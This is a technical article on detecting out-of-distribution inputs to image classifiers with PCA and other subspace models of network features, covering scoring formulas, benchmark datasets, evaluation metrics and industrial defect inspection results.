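# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with linear and nonlinear subspace models of neural network features

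## The detection task, network features and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained neural network is unlike its training data. An image classifier has no built-in way to do this, because it divides its probability among a fixed list of classes whatever the picture shows. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A network trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, was given a picture from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of the ten objects. The equivalent figure for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph was 1.0, so the probabilities barely distinguished the two pictures.

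Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call confident errors of this kind silent failures. They do the most harm when someone acts on the model's answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic model that classifies a difficult case confidently when it should pass it to a person.

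Subspace methods use the numbers computed inside the network instead of its final output. Each layer turns an input into a long list of numbers, and the lists for familiar inputs fill only a small part of the possible space. A detector can model that part as a flat subspace or a curved surface and flag inputs that fall outside it. Flat models take little computation to fit and run. Curved models take more, and it is hard to know when they improve detection enough to justify the extra computation.

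### Familiar and unfamiliar data

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same distribution as the network's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from some other distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, also requires that some region hold nearly all of the OOD distribution's probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. Pictures of cars meet this condition for a classifier of animals. Experimenters rarely check the condition directly. They treat one whole dataset as ID and other datasets with different classes as OOD, then remove what overlap they can find.

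*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways new data can differ from the training data: semantic shift, which introduces new classes, and covariate shift, which changes the style or setting of the input. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses this distinction to group its datasets. Near OOD data differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far OOD data also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near OOD and SVHN is far OOD.

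These labels are imprecise. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, which makes it hard to say what is close to them in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and found SVHN to be at an intermediate distance from CIFAR-10. Images with covariate shift alone are also difficult to handle. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID by the usual convention if the classifier was trained to recognize dogs, but every detector that Zhang and colleagues tried had difficulty once the ID test set included such altered images.

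Most experiments use the same few image collections. For tests on ImageNet-1K, Huang and Li (*MOS*, 2021) selected the parts of iNaturalist, SUN and Places whose classes do not appear in ImageNet-1K, and later researchers have mostly used the same selection.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes | ID, or near OOD for CIFAR-100 |
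| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images of the same size in 100 classes | ID, or near OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographed house numbers | OOD for CIFAR, sometimes ID |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes, cropped or shrunk | OOD for CIFAR |
| ImageNet-1K | More than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID |
| iNaturalist | Plants and animals; tests use 10,000 images of 110 kinds of plant | OOD for ImageNet-1K |
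| SUN | Scenes; tests use 10,000 images from 50 nature categories | OOD for ImageNet-1K |
| Places | Scenes; tests use 10,000 images from 50 categories | OOD for ImageNet-1K |
| Textures | 5,640 images of textural patterns | OOD for CIFAR and ImageNet-1K |

Results on LSUN need some caution because the images in its resized version contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up without using what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues left this version out for that reason, but several early subspace results depend partly on it.

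### From image to logits

A network processes an input in a series of layers. Early layers are close to the input and late layers are close to the output. The numbers that a given layer outputs for one input form its feature vector, written $h$. The penultimate layer is the last one before the linear classifier, which multiplies $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$:

$$z = Wh + b$$

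The entries of $z$ are the logits, one raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$. In a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, $h$ has 512 entries and $z$ has ten. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most papers compare a new detector with two baselines that need nothing beyond the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the $p_c$. Low confidence suggests an OOD input, so as a score that rises with unfamiliarity it becomes

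$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy, which in its simplest form is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The house number's energy was −7.11, against −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph, a clear gap even though their softmax probabilities were almost the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. The published figures imply that the largest logit was about 7.1 for the house number and 11.2 for the photograph. Each was well above the other nine logits for its image, and softmax reflects that margin but discards the logits' overall level. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes softmax as a ranking of each output against the others, with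 no absolute measure of confidence.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

Both baselines are OOD scores, numbers $s(x)$ that are higher the more unusual the input looks. A detector flags the input as OOD if $s(x)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise accepts it as ID. Raising $\lambda$ reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs, so researchers usually report two figures that do not depend on anyone's choice of $\lambda$.

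AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A "false positive" here is an OOD input accepted as ID, rather than an ID input flagged as OOD.

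Suppose five ID inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD inputs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD inputs at 5 and 6 each score higher than four of the ID inputs, and the other three score higher than all five, so the OOD input has the higher score in 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 pairs. AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. For FPR95, at least 95% of the ID inputs must be accepted. Four out of five is only 80%, so the threshold must be 7 to accept all five. The OOD inputs scoring 5 and 6 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. Without the ID input that scores 7, the threshold would drop to 4 and FPR95 would be 0%.

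FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same two detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, switching from the softmax score to the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Papers also differ in which group they call positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their false positives are ID inputs wrongly flagged, and their figure for FPR at 95% is not comparable with the one defined here. AUROC comes out the same either way. Their AUROC results for the two baselines, in per cent, give a sense of what a new detector has to beat:

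| Training data (network) | Softmax, near | Energy, near | Softmax, far | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | 80.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the differences between the baselines are about as large as the variation between training runs. The energy score clearly helps only on far OOD data, and it helps most on ImageNet-1K. With CIFAR-100, the far sets were, if anything, harder to detect than the near ones. The number of classes also matters. When Huang and Li trained networks on growing subsets of ImageNet-1K, the FPR95 of the softmax baseline rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000.

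### Why features might lie near a surface

The case for looking at feature vectors starts from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data with very many coordinates lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved and possibly with many dimensions, that looks flat up close. An image made of randomly chosen pixels is almost certainly noise, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that only a small subset of possible images are valid images of faces. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) traces such structure to physical constraints. Photographs of one object in different light and from different angles may each contain millions of pixel values, but they vary in only a few ways.

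A sheet of paper shows how the shape of a surface affects whether a flat model can describe it. When the sheet lies on a table, two directions are enough to describe every point on it. A flat model with those two directions fits perfectly, and any point above the table is clearly off the sheet. If the sheet is rolled into a loose scroll, two numbers still locate any point on the paper, but the smallest flat subspace that contains the scroll is all of three-dimensional space. The flat model therefore fits a point in the gap between two turns of the scroll as well as it fits a point on the paper.

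*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) applies the hypothesis to features instead of images and counts directions with PCA, which finds the straight directions along which data vary most. In the last of three layers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 29 of 512 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The two earlier layers needed 239 of 256 and 463 of 512 directions to reach the same share. A high count could mean that the features fill the space, or that they lie on a thin surface that curves through most of it, as the scroll does.

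Measuring the true dimension would settle the question, but the usual estimates are unreliable. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) examines estimates based on the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. These estimates typically rise through the early layers and fall in later ones. The paper proves that in most networks the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, because nearly all common layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and such maps cannot add dimensions. The estimates must therefore reflect something other than the true dimension. The paper also notes that the manifold hypothesis is still disputed, and that images of different classes may lie on separate surfaces, each with its own dimension. So the hypothesis is a reason to try a subspace model for detection, but each model still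 has to be tested.

### From confidence scores to subspaces

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave out-of-distribution detection its current name in 2016, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Their baseline used a classifier's softmax confidence as the detection score. A classifier of handwritten digits assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high to be read as a probability. Real digits generally scored even higher, so the baseline separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

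Two years later Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's features instead of its output. They modelled each class's feature vectors as a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for every class, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class's centre, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, FPR95 fell from 67.5% for softmax to 45.5%. It fell to 3.6% when they also perturbed the input slightly and combined scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples. The advantage did not carry over to the larger ImageNet-1K, where Huang and Li measured an average AUROC of 62.0% for the Mahalanobis score and 79.3% for plain softmax.

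Ahuja and colleagues questioned the assumption that all classes share one shape, which they thought reasonable only at the output. They gave each class its own Gaussian or mixture of Gaussians, and the gains were larger in layers farther from the output. At the earliest of three layers in a DenseNet, another convolutional network, separate shapes raised AUROC on SVHN from 51.1% to 78.1%. Richer models need more data to fit, so they first used PCA to shorten the feature vectors. At this stage they used the subspace only for that purpose and discarded whatever lay outside it.

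Ndiour and colleagues noticed that the part of a feature vector discarded by the projection was also informative. An OOD vector can land among the ID vectors once projected onto the subspace, and a Gaussian fitted there will then classify it as ID. The distance between the original vector and its projection still distinguishes it from ID vectors. They called this distance the reconstruction error and used it as a score, with both PCA and kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can fit curved data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, PCA did better at the latest layer, with an AUROC of 96.7% to kernel PCA's 93.9%. At the middle layer PCA dropped to 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, while kernel PCA reached 92.4%. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022), the same team dropped the Gaussians and used only the reconstruction error.

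Later comparisons suggest that the choice of network matters as much as the choice of layer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on reconstruction and residuals did best mainly on fine-tuned vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, while other kinds of score did better on convolutional networks.

Building a subspace detector takes five steps:

1. Choose a layer, and run the ID training inputs through the network to collect their feature vectors.
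2. Fit a flat or curved subspace to those vectors, leaving the network itself unchanged.
3. Score each new input by how far its feature vector lies from the subspace.
4. Set the threshold on ID inputs kept out of the fitting, so that the detector accepts a chosen share of them, often 95%.
5. Test the detector on ID and OOD inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

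## Fitting a linear subspace with PCA and scoring new inputs

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat subspace that lies closest to a set of points. Fitting a PCA detector requires running the in-distribution training data through the network once and decomposing one matrix. Once the network has run on a new input, scoring it takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

### The procedure step by step

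The detector needs one vector for each training input, but a convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers, with $C$ channels that each cover an $H \times W$ grid of positions in the image. Average pooling replaces each channel's grid with its mean, which leaves a vector of $C$ numbers. Flattening puts all $C \times H \times W$ numbers into one vector, which preserves the position each number came from. For a block of 256 channels on an 8×8 grid, pooling gives 256 entries and flattening gives 16,384. When Ndiour and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline in 2020, its performance varied significantly with the amount of pooling, and they reported the best setting they could find.

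Call the resulting vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each with $d$ entries. Their mean and covariance matrix are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top$$

PCA takes the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These are perpendicular directions $u_j$ of length one that satisfy

$$\Sigma u_j = \lambda_j u_j, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$$

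The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the ID vectors along $u_j$. The vectors vary most along $u_1$; among directions perpendicular to $u_1$, they vary most along $u_2$, and so on. The detector keeps the first $q$ eigenvectors in a matrix $U_q$, whose columns span the principal subspace. A singular value decomposition of the centred data gives the same directions without computing $\Sigma$, and *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this method.

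To score a new input, the detector subtracts the training mean from its feature vector $h$, projects the result onto the kept directions, and reconstructs a full-length vector from the projection:

$$t = U_q^\top (h - \mu), \qquad \hat h = \mu + U_q t$$

The $q$ entries of $t$ are coordinates within the subspace, and $\hat h$ is the point of the subspace nearest to $h$. The OOD score is the reconstruction error:

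$$r(h) = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert$$

This error depends only on the discarded directions. All $d$ eigenvectors together form a complete set of axes, so the centred vector is a sum of steps along them, with step lengths $t_j = u_j^\top (h - \mu)$:

$$h - \mu = \sum_{j=1}^{q} t_j u_j + \sum_{j=q+1}^{d} t_j u_j$$

The sum over the first $q$ directions is exactly $\hat h - \mu$. Subtracting it leaves the sum over the discarded directions, which is the residual. Because the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the squared length of the residual is the sum of its squared steps. With $U_\perp$ for the matrix of discarded eigenvectors,

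$$r(h)^2 = \sum_{j=q+1}^{d} t_j^2 = \lVert U_\perp^\top (h - \mu) \rVert^2$$

By Pythagoras's theorem, $r(h)^2$ also equals $\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2$. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) uses this form because it avoids computing $\hat h$.

The average squared error on the training vectors is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, $\lambda_{q+1} + \dots + \lambda_d$, which is the smallest error any flat $q$-dimensional subspace can achieve. This guarantee applies only to ID data. PCA uses no OOD examples, so OOD vectors need not differ from ID vectors along the discarded directions, and the plain residual can fail badly on ImageNet-1K.

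### Choosing how many directions to keep

The usual rule sets $q$ by explained variance. It keeps the smallest number of directions that together carry at least a share $\tau$ of the total:

$$q = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge \tau \right\}$$

For each layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Ndiour and colleagues used this rule with $\tau = 0.995$ to set the number of directions. They also reported the rank of the data, which is the number of independent directions the training vectors span.

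| Layer tested | Entries in feature vector | Rank | Directions kept at 99.5% | Directions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 512 | 85 | 29 | 483 |
| Middle | 256 | 255 | 239 | 17 |
| Earliest | 512 | 478 | 463 | 49 |

At the latest layer, the training vectors do not vary at all in 427 of the 512 directions, and another 56 directions share the last 0.5% of the variance. An OOD vector can therefore leave the subspace along 483 directions. At the middle layer, it can do so along only 17, because ID variation fills nearly the whole space. The 99.5% rule therefore produces very different detectors at the two layers.

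Choosing $\tau$ involves a trade-off. If $q$ is too small, the residual includes ordinary ID variation, which raises the scores of familiar inputs. Making $q$ too large adds directions in which OOD inputs differ to the subspace, so their residuals shrink. Explained variance measures only how well the subspace fits ID data, so it can't show how q affects OOD residuals. In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues chose the retained share using a separate image collection, Tiny ImageNet, as sample OOD data. Their search was coarse, and they found that the settings also worked well on the OOD sets in the actual tests.

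More recent work fixes the share of variance to keep. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, keep 99% when they look for defects in photographs of manufactured objects. On VisA, a dataset of such photographs, they fitted the subspace to one normal image per category and varied the share $\tau$. AUROC was 92.2% at $\tau = 0.95$ and 92.5% at $\tau = 0.99$, so the exact value made little difference in that range. At $\tau = 1$ it fell to 35.3%, because a subspace that keeps every direction reconstructs every vector perfectly, leaving only rounding error in the residual.

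### Distance inside the subspace

The residual is the same wherever in the subspace the projection $\hat h$ lands. A vector can lie exactly in the subspace and still be far from every training vector. A second score measures this by comparing each coordinate with the spread of the ID data in its direction:

$$m(h)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean within the subspace. A step of one standard deviation from the mean along any kept direction adds 1 to it.

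To compare the two scores, suppose the ID features have three entries with mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 0.04, and that the eigenvectors lie along the three axes. The first two directions account for 13 of the total variance of 13.04, or 99.7%, so the 99.5% rule gives $q = 2$. A point's residual is then the absolute value of its third entry. If the ID features are Gaussian, 95% of them have a residual below 0.39, and 95% have a squared distance inside the subspace below 5.99. These values serve as the two thresholds.

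| Feature vector | Residual $r$ | Squared distance inside, $m^2$ | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 9/9 + 4/4 = 2 | Neither score |
| (1, 1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1/9 + 1/4 ≈ 0.36 | Residual only |
| (12, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 144/9 = 16 | Distance inside only |

The vector (1, 1, 1.5) is closer to the mean than (3, 2, 0.2), with Euclidean distances of 2.1 and 3.6. It is unusual only because it is 1.5 units from the mean in a direction where ID features are typically 0.2 units away. The vector (12, 0, 0.1) differs from the mean in a direction where ID features vary more, but it is four standard deviations away, much farther than they normally are.

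Ndiour and colleagues called the two kinds of score "complementary by design" for this reason, but left combining them to future work.

#### Shared and separate class covariances

A single mean is a crude description of a classifier's features, which tend to form one cluster per class. The usual refinement models the coordinates $t$ of each class $c$ as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $m_c$ and a covariance matrix $S_c$. The squared Mahalanobis distance from class $c$ is

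$$M_c(t) = (t - m_c)^\top S_c^{-1} (t - m_c)$$

and the log-likelihood of $t$ under that class is

$$\log p(t \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left( M_c(t) + \log \det S_c + q \log 2\pi \right)$$

The OOD score is the smallest value of $-\log p(t \mid c)$ over the classes. If all classes share one covariance matrix, $\log\det S_c$ is constant, and ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class. If each class has its own matrix, the $\log\det S_c$ term offsets the advantage of classes with a wide spread, which would otherwise seem close to almost every input.

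Lee and colleagues supported their shared covariance with an argument from classical statistics. When classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, the probability of each class given the features is a softmax over linear scores, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. This makes equal covariances plausible at the penultimate layer, but does not guarantee that a trained network has them. Ndiour and colleagues found a counterexample by training a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with only three numbers in its penultimate layer so that they could plot the features. One class spread out mainly along a single axis while the others did not, so no single covariance matrix could fit all four.

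The assumption also fails in larger networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares the feature lengths that the fitted Gaussians predict for each class with the lengths that actually occur, and finds a clear mismatch that makes detection worse. A further variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance from the overall mean of the ID data, measured with their overall covariance:

$$\text{RMD}_c(h) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_{\text{shared}}^{-1} (h - \mu_c) - (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

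Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ in the original feature space and $\Sigma_{\text{shared}}$ is the covariance around the class means. The subtraction removes the part of the distance that reflects how unusual the input is for ID data in general and leaves the class-specific part.

Fitting a separate covariance matrix for each class requires estimating 131,328 free values per class when the features have 512 entries. At the latest ResNet-18 layer, the full matrix has rank 85 and therefore no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined without some correction. Projecting the features onto 29 directions first reduces the free values to 435 per class and, given enough varied data, makes each matrix invertible.

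#### Weighting the discarded directions

The Mahalanobis distance can also cover all $d$ directions, provided that none has zero variance. In that case the sum splits in two:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j} = m(h)^2 + \sum_{j=q+1}^{d} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The second term is a residual that divides each squared step by the variance in its direction. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) uses this expansion to show that the directions with the smallest variance get the most weight. In the example above, the full sum is 3 for (3, 2, 0.2), 56.6 for (1, 1, 1.5) and 16.3 for (12, 0, 0.1), so one score separates both unusual points from the ordinary one. With real features the division is riskier, because small variances are hard to estimate and errors in them change the score a lot.

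The plain residual avoids this risk by giving every discarded direction equal weight, which may waste information. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tested unequal weighting on medical images, replacing PCA with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector and then restores it. More than 90% of the variance of the autoencoder's ID residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. OOD residuals stood out most in the remaining directions, where ID residuals hardly varied. Scoring the autoencoder's residuals by plain length gave an average AUROC of 81.6% over tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, while scoring them by Mahalanobis distance gave 86.0%. The plain PCA residual reached 85.0%, so the autoencoder did better than PCA only when its residuals were scored by Mahalanobis distance. A Mahalanobis detector with class labels and length normalisation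 reached 85.3%, barely more than the PCA residual, which needs no labels.

#### When the second score helps

The benefit of adding the distance inside the subspace depends on the kind of OOD input. It doesn't seem to help with defects in manufactured objects. Pröll and Hegenbart extended a residual detector to a full Gaussian likelihood, which includes the distance inside the subspace. With a single subspace, image-level AUROC on VisA changed by 0.04 percentage points, and the detector became slightly worse at locating the defects. A scratch or a stain probably produces features outside the subspace, so the residual already captures most of the signal.

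Near OOD images are a different case. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, argue that such images activate the features typical of their predicted class about as strongly as ID images do, which leaves little for a residual to detect. They chose 16 directions for each ImageNet-1K class and measured the Mahalanobis distance within them, using a separate covariance matrix for each class. They then combined this distance with the score $s(x)$ of an existing detector:

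$$s_{\text{combined}}(x) = \frac{s(x) - \nu_s}{\sigma_s} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{M(x) - \nu_M}{\sigma_M}$$

The means $\nu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from ID validation images and put the two scores on the same scale. Adding the scores improved near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks tested. One of these detectors, ViM, adds the length of the PCA residual to information from the logits. On a ResNet-50, its near-OOD AUROC rose from 72.0% to 77.4%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 92.6% to 94.8%. Some detectors that were already strong on far-OOD data lost about a percentage point of AUROC there.

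Shin and Kim took these 16 directions from a sparse autoencoder rather than from PCA. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Using 16 random directions instead gave no near-OOD gain over a strong Mahalanobis baseline. Replacing the separate covariances with a shared matrix kept only part of the improvement, and almost none of it on the ResNet-50.

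### One subspace for all classes, or one for each

The same question of sharing arises for the subspace itself. A global model fits one subspace to all ID features, while a per-class model fits a mean $\mu_c$ and a matrix of directions $U_c$ to each class separately. With per-class subspaces, a new input can take the smallest of its residuals as its score:

$$r(h) = \min_c \left\lVert (I - U_c U_c^\top)(h - \mu_c) \right\rVert$$

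Alternatively, the detector can use only the subspace of the class that the network predicts, which saves computation but relies on the prediction.

Fitting a separate subspace to each class can detect deviations that a single global subspace misses. For example, in three-dimensional space, class A might be centred at (0, 0, 0) and vary only along the first axis, while class B is centred at (20, 0, 0) and varies only along the second. A global subspace must contain both axes. The point (0, 8, 0) lies in that plane, so its global residual is zero, although it resembles no member of either class. It is 8 units from class A's line and 20 from class B's, so its per-class residual is the smaller distance, 8.

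The covariance matrix shows where the extra directions of a global subspace come from. If class $c$ contains a share $\pi_c$ of the data and has covariance $\Sigma_c$, then

$$\Sigma = \sum_c \pi_c \Sigma_c + \sum_c \pi_c (\mu_c - \mu)(\mu_c - \mu)^\top$$

With ten classes, the differences between their means span at most nine dimensions. Any further directions must come from variation within classes. If the classes vary in different directions, a global subspace has to include all of those directions, and deviations along any of them then go undetected in every class.

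Pröll and Hegenbart measured the size of this effect in the features of small image patches. They grouped similar patches into 128 clusters, which serve as classes, and fitted a subspace to each. A single global subspace needed about 940 of 1,536 directions to keep 99% of the variance, while the median cluster needed about 312. The tighter subspaces improved detection when the normal images were more varied. On VisA, image-level AUROC rose by 2.8 points for circuit boards and 2.0 points for images that show several copies of an object. It fell by 0.7 points for images of a single object, where the global subspace already reached 97.6%.

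Taking the smallest residual can also make detection worse. With only two clusters, AUROC on VisA fell from 94.1% to 91.8%. Pröll and Hegenbart traced part of the loss to the unequal sizes of the subspaces. A subspace with many directions reconstructs almost any vector well, so it often gives the smallest residual even when the input has little to do with its cluster. The same problem can occur with per-class subspaces if one class needs many more directions than another.

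Ndiour and colleagues recommend a global subspace when there are no class labels, or when each class has few examples compared with the length of the feature vector. ImageNet-1K has roughly 1,200 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 entries in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, so a full covariance matrix for one class has no inverse. Per-class subspaces are a better option when there are few classes, many examples of each, and clearly separate clusters.

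The amount of data may matter less than these rules suggest. In their 2022 experiments, Ndiour and colleagues fitted per-class subspaces with progressively less training data. Even with a fifth of the data, which is only about 100 images per class for CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by less than one point in most cases. In the earlier version of the experiment, AUROC fell by more than five points in a few cases, so the effect of a small training set is still worth checking.

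### Finding defects in manufactured objects

Industrial inspection is now one of the main uses of the PCA residual. The ID data are photographs of flawless products, and the OOD data are photographs of damaged ones. Usually, the network is trained on other images, and only the PCA step uses photographs of the product. Each product has its own subspace, so no class labels are needed.

The standard test is MVTec AD, a 2019 image collection. According to *MambaADv2* (2026), it has 5,354 images of ten kinds of object and five kinds of texture, with 3,629 flawless images for training and 1,725 for testing. Ndiour and colleagues tested the PCA residual on it in 2022, using features from one layer of an EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They compared the residual with PatchCore, which stores the features of many normal patches and measures the distance from a new patch's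 features to the nearest stored ones.

| Detector | MVTec AD, average AUROC | Magnetic Tile, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| PatchCore | 99.1% | 97.9% |

PatchCore did slightly better on MVTec AD, and the PCA residual did better on Magnetic Tile, a smaller set of tile-surface images. The PCA result depended heavily on the choice of network. In *FRE*, Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) also tried three other networks on MVTec AD, and the average fell to 94.2% with a ResNet-50, 94.1% with a ResNet-18 and 91.1% with a VGG16. The PCA method's clearer advantage was speed. On a server processor without a graphics card, fitting the subspace for one product took 6 to 11 seconds. The EfficientNet-B5 version then processed about 61 images per second, including the time to load each image and run the network.

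These detectors train on very few images. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists between 60 and 391 flawless training images per MVTec AD category. If each of 60 images gives one flattened vector, the centred data span at most 59 dimensions, however long the vectors are, so the subspace describes little more than mixtures of the training images.

#### From a residual to a map of the defect

An inspector also needs to know where the defect is. The residual can show this because it has as many entries as the original block of features. In the method of Ndiour and colleagues, the detector flattens the block, subtracts the reconstruction, and arranges the resulting vector $e$ as a block again. It then averages over the channels at each position $(i, j)$:

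$$A(i,j) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} e(c, i, j)$$

Enlarging $A$ to the size of the photograph gives a heat map with high values over the defect. Positive and negative errors at the same position can cancel out in this form of the equation. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents that.

With a ResNet-50, the map from one middle layer gave a pixel-level AUROC of 97.8%. Taking the geometric mean of the maps from three neighbouring layers raised this to 98.2%. Pixel-level AUROC gives large defects most of the weight, so papers also report per-region overlap (PRO), which counts each defective region equally whatever its size. Combining the maps raised PRO from 92.5% to 93.9%.

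Newer detectors divide the image into patches before they apply PCA. Lendering and colleagues use DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, which produces one feature vector for each patch of 14×14 pixels. They fit one subspace to the patch vectors from all normal images, and each patch's value on the map is its squared residual. Defects usually cover a small part of the image, so averaging over all patches would dilute their effect on the score. The image's score is therefore the mean of the highest 1% of patch scores. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same rule with a smaller network. Each image there has 1,369 patches, so the score is the mean of the top 14.

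Using patches also provides many more vectors for fitting the subspace. Lendering and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD with only one normal image per category and 30 rotated copies of it. With all the training images, they reached 99.2%, compared with 99.5% for AnomalyDINO, a detector that stores normal patches and searches for the nearest one. On VisA, the subspace did better, with 98.2% compared with 97.6% for AnomalyDINO.

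The MVTec AD transistor category illustrates two weaknesses of this approach. In some defective images, the transistor is missing from the circuit board. Each patch of bare board looks normal by itself, so its residual can stay low, and PRO for the category was only 68.9% with one training image. In other images, the transistor is at the wrong angle. Lendering and colleagues normally leave the rotated copies out of the fit for this category. When they included them, AUROC fell from 96.6% to 89.1%, because the subspace then covered rotation, which counts as a defect here.

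#### MVTec AD in 2025 and 2026

MVTec AD no longer distinguishes very well between good detectors. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025), a review, cites a method with an image-level AUROC of 99.8%. PatchCore and the PCA residual were already near this score in 2022, 0.7 points apart. Researchers still report results on MVTec AD, partly to allow comparison with earlier work.

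High scores on MVTec AD may not carry over to a factory, since its photographs show well-aligned objects under controlled conditions. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version with the same objects and defects but random textures as backgrounds. Popular detectors scored between 1.7 and 16 percentage points lower on this version, and their ranking sometimes changed. A successor, MVTec AD 2, adds transparent and reflective surfaces, overlapping objects and normal samples that vary widely. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods score below 30% on the hardest categories of MVTec AD 2, such as cans and rice.

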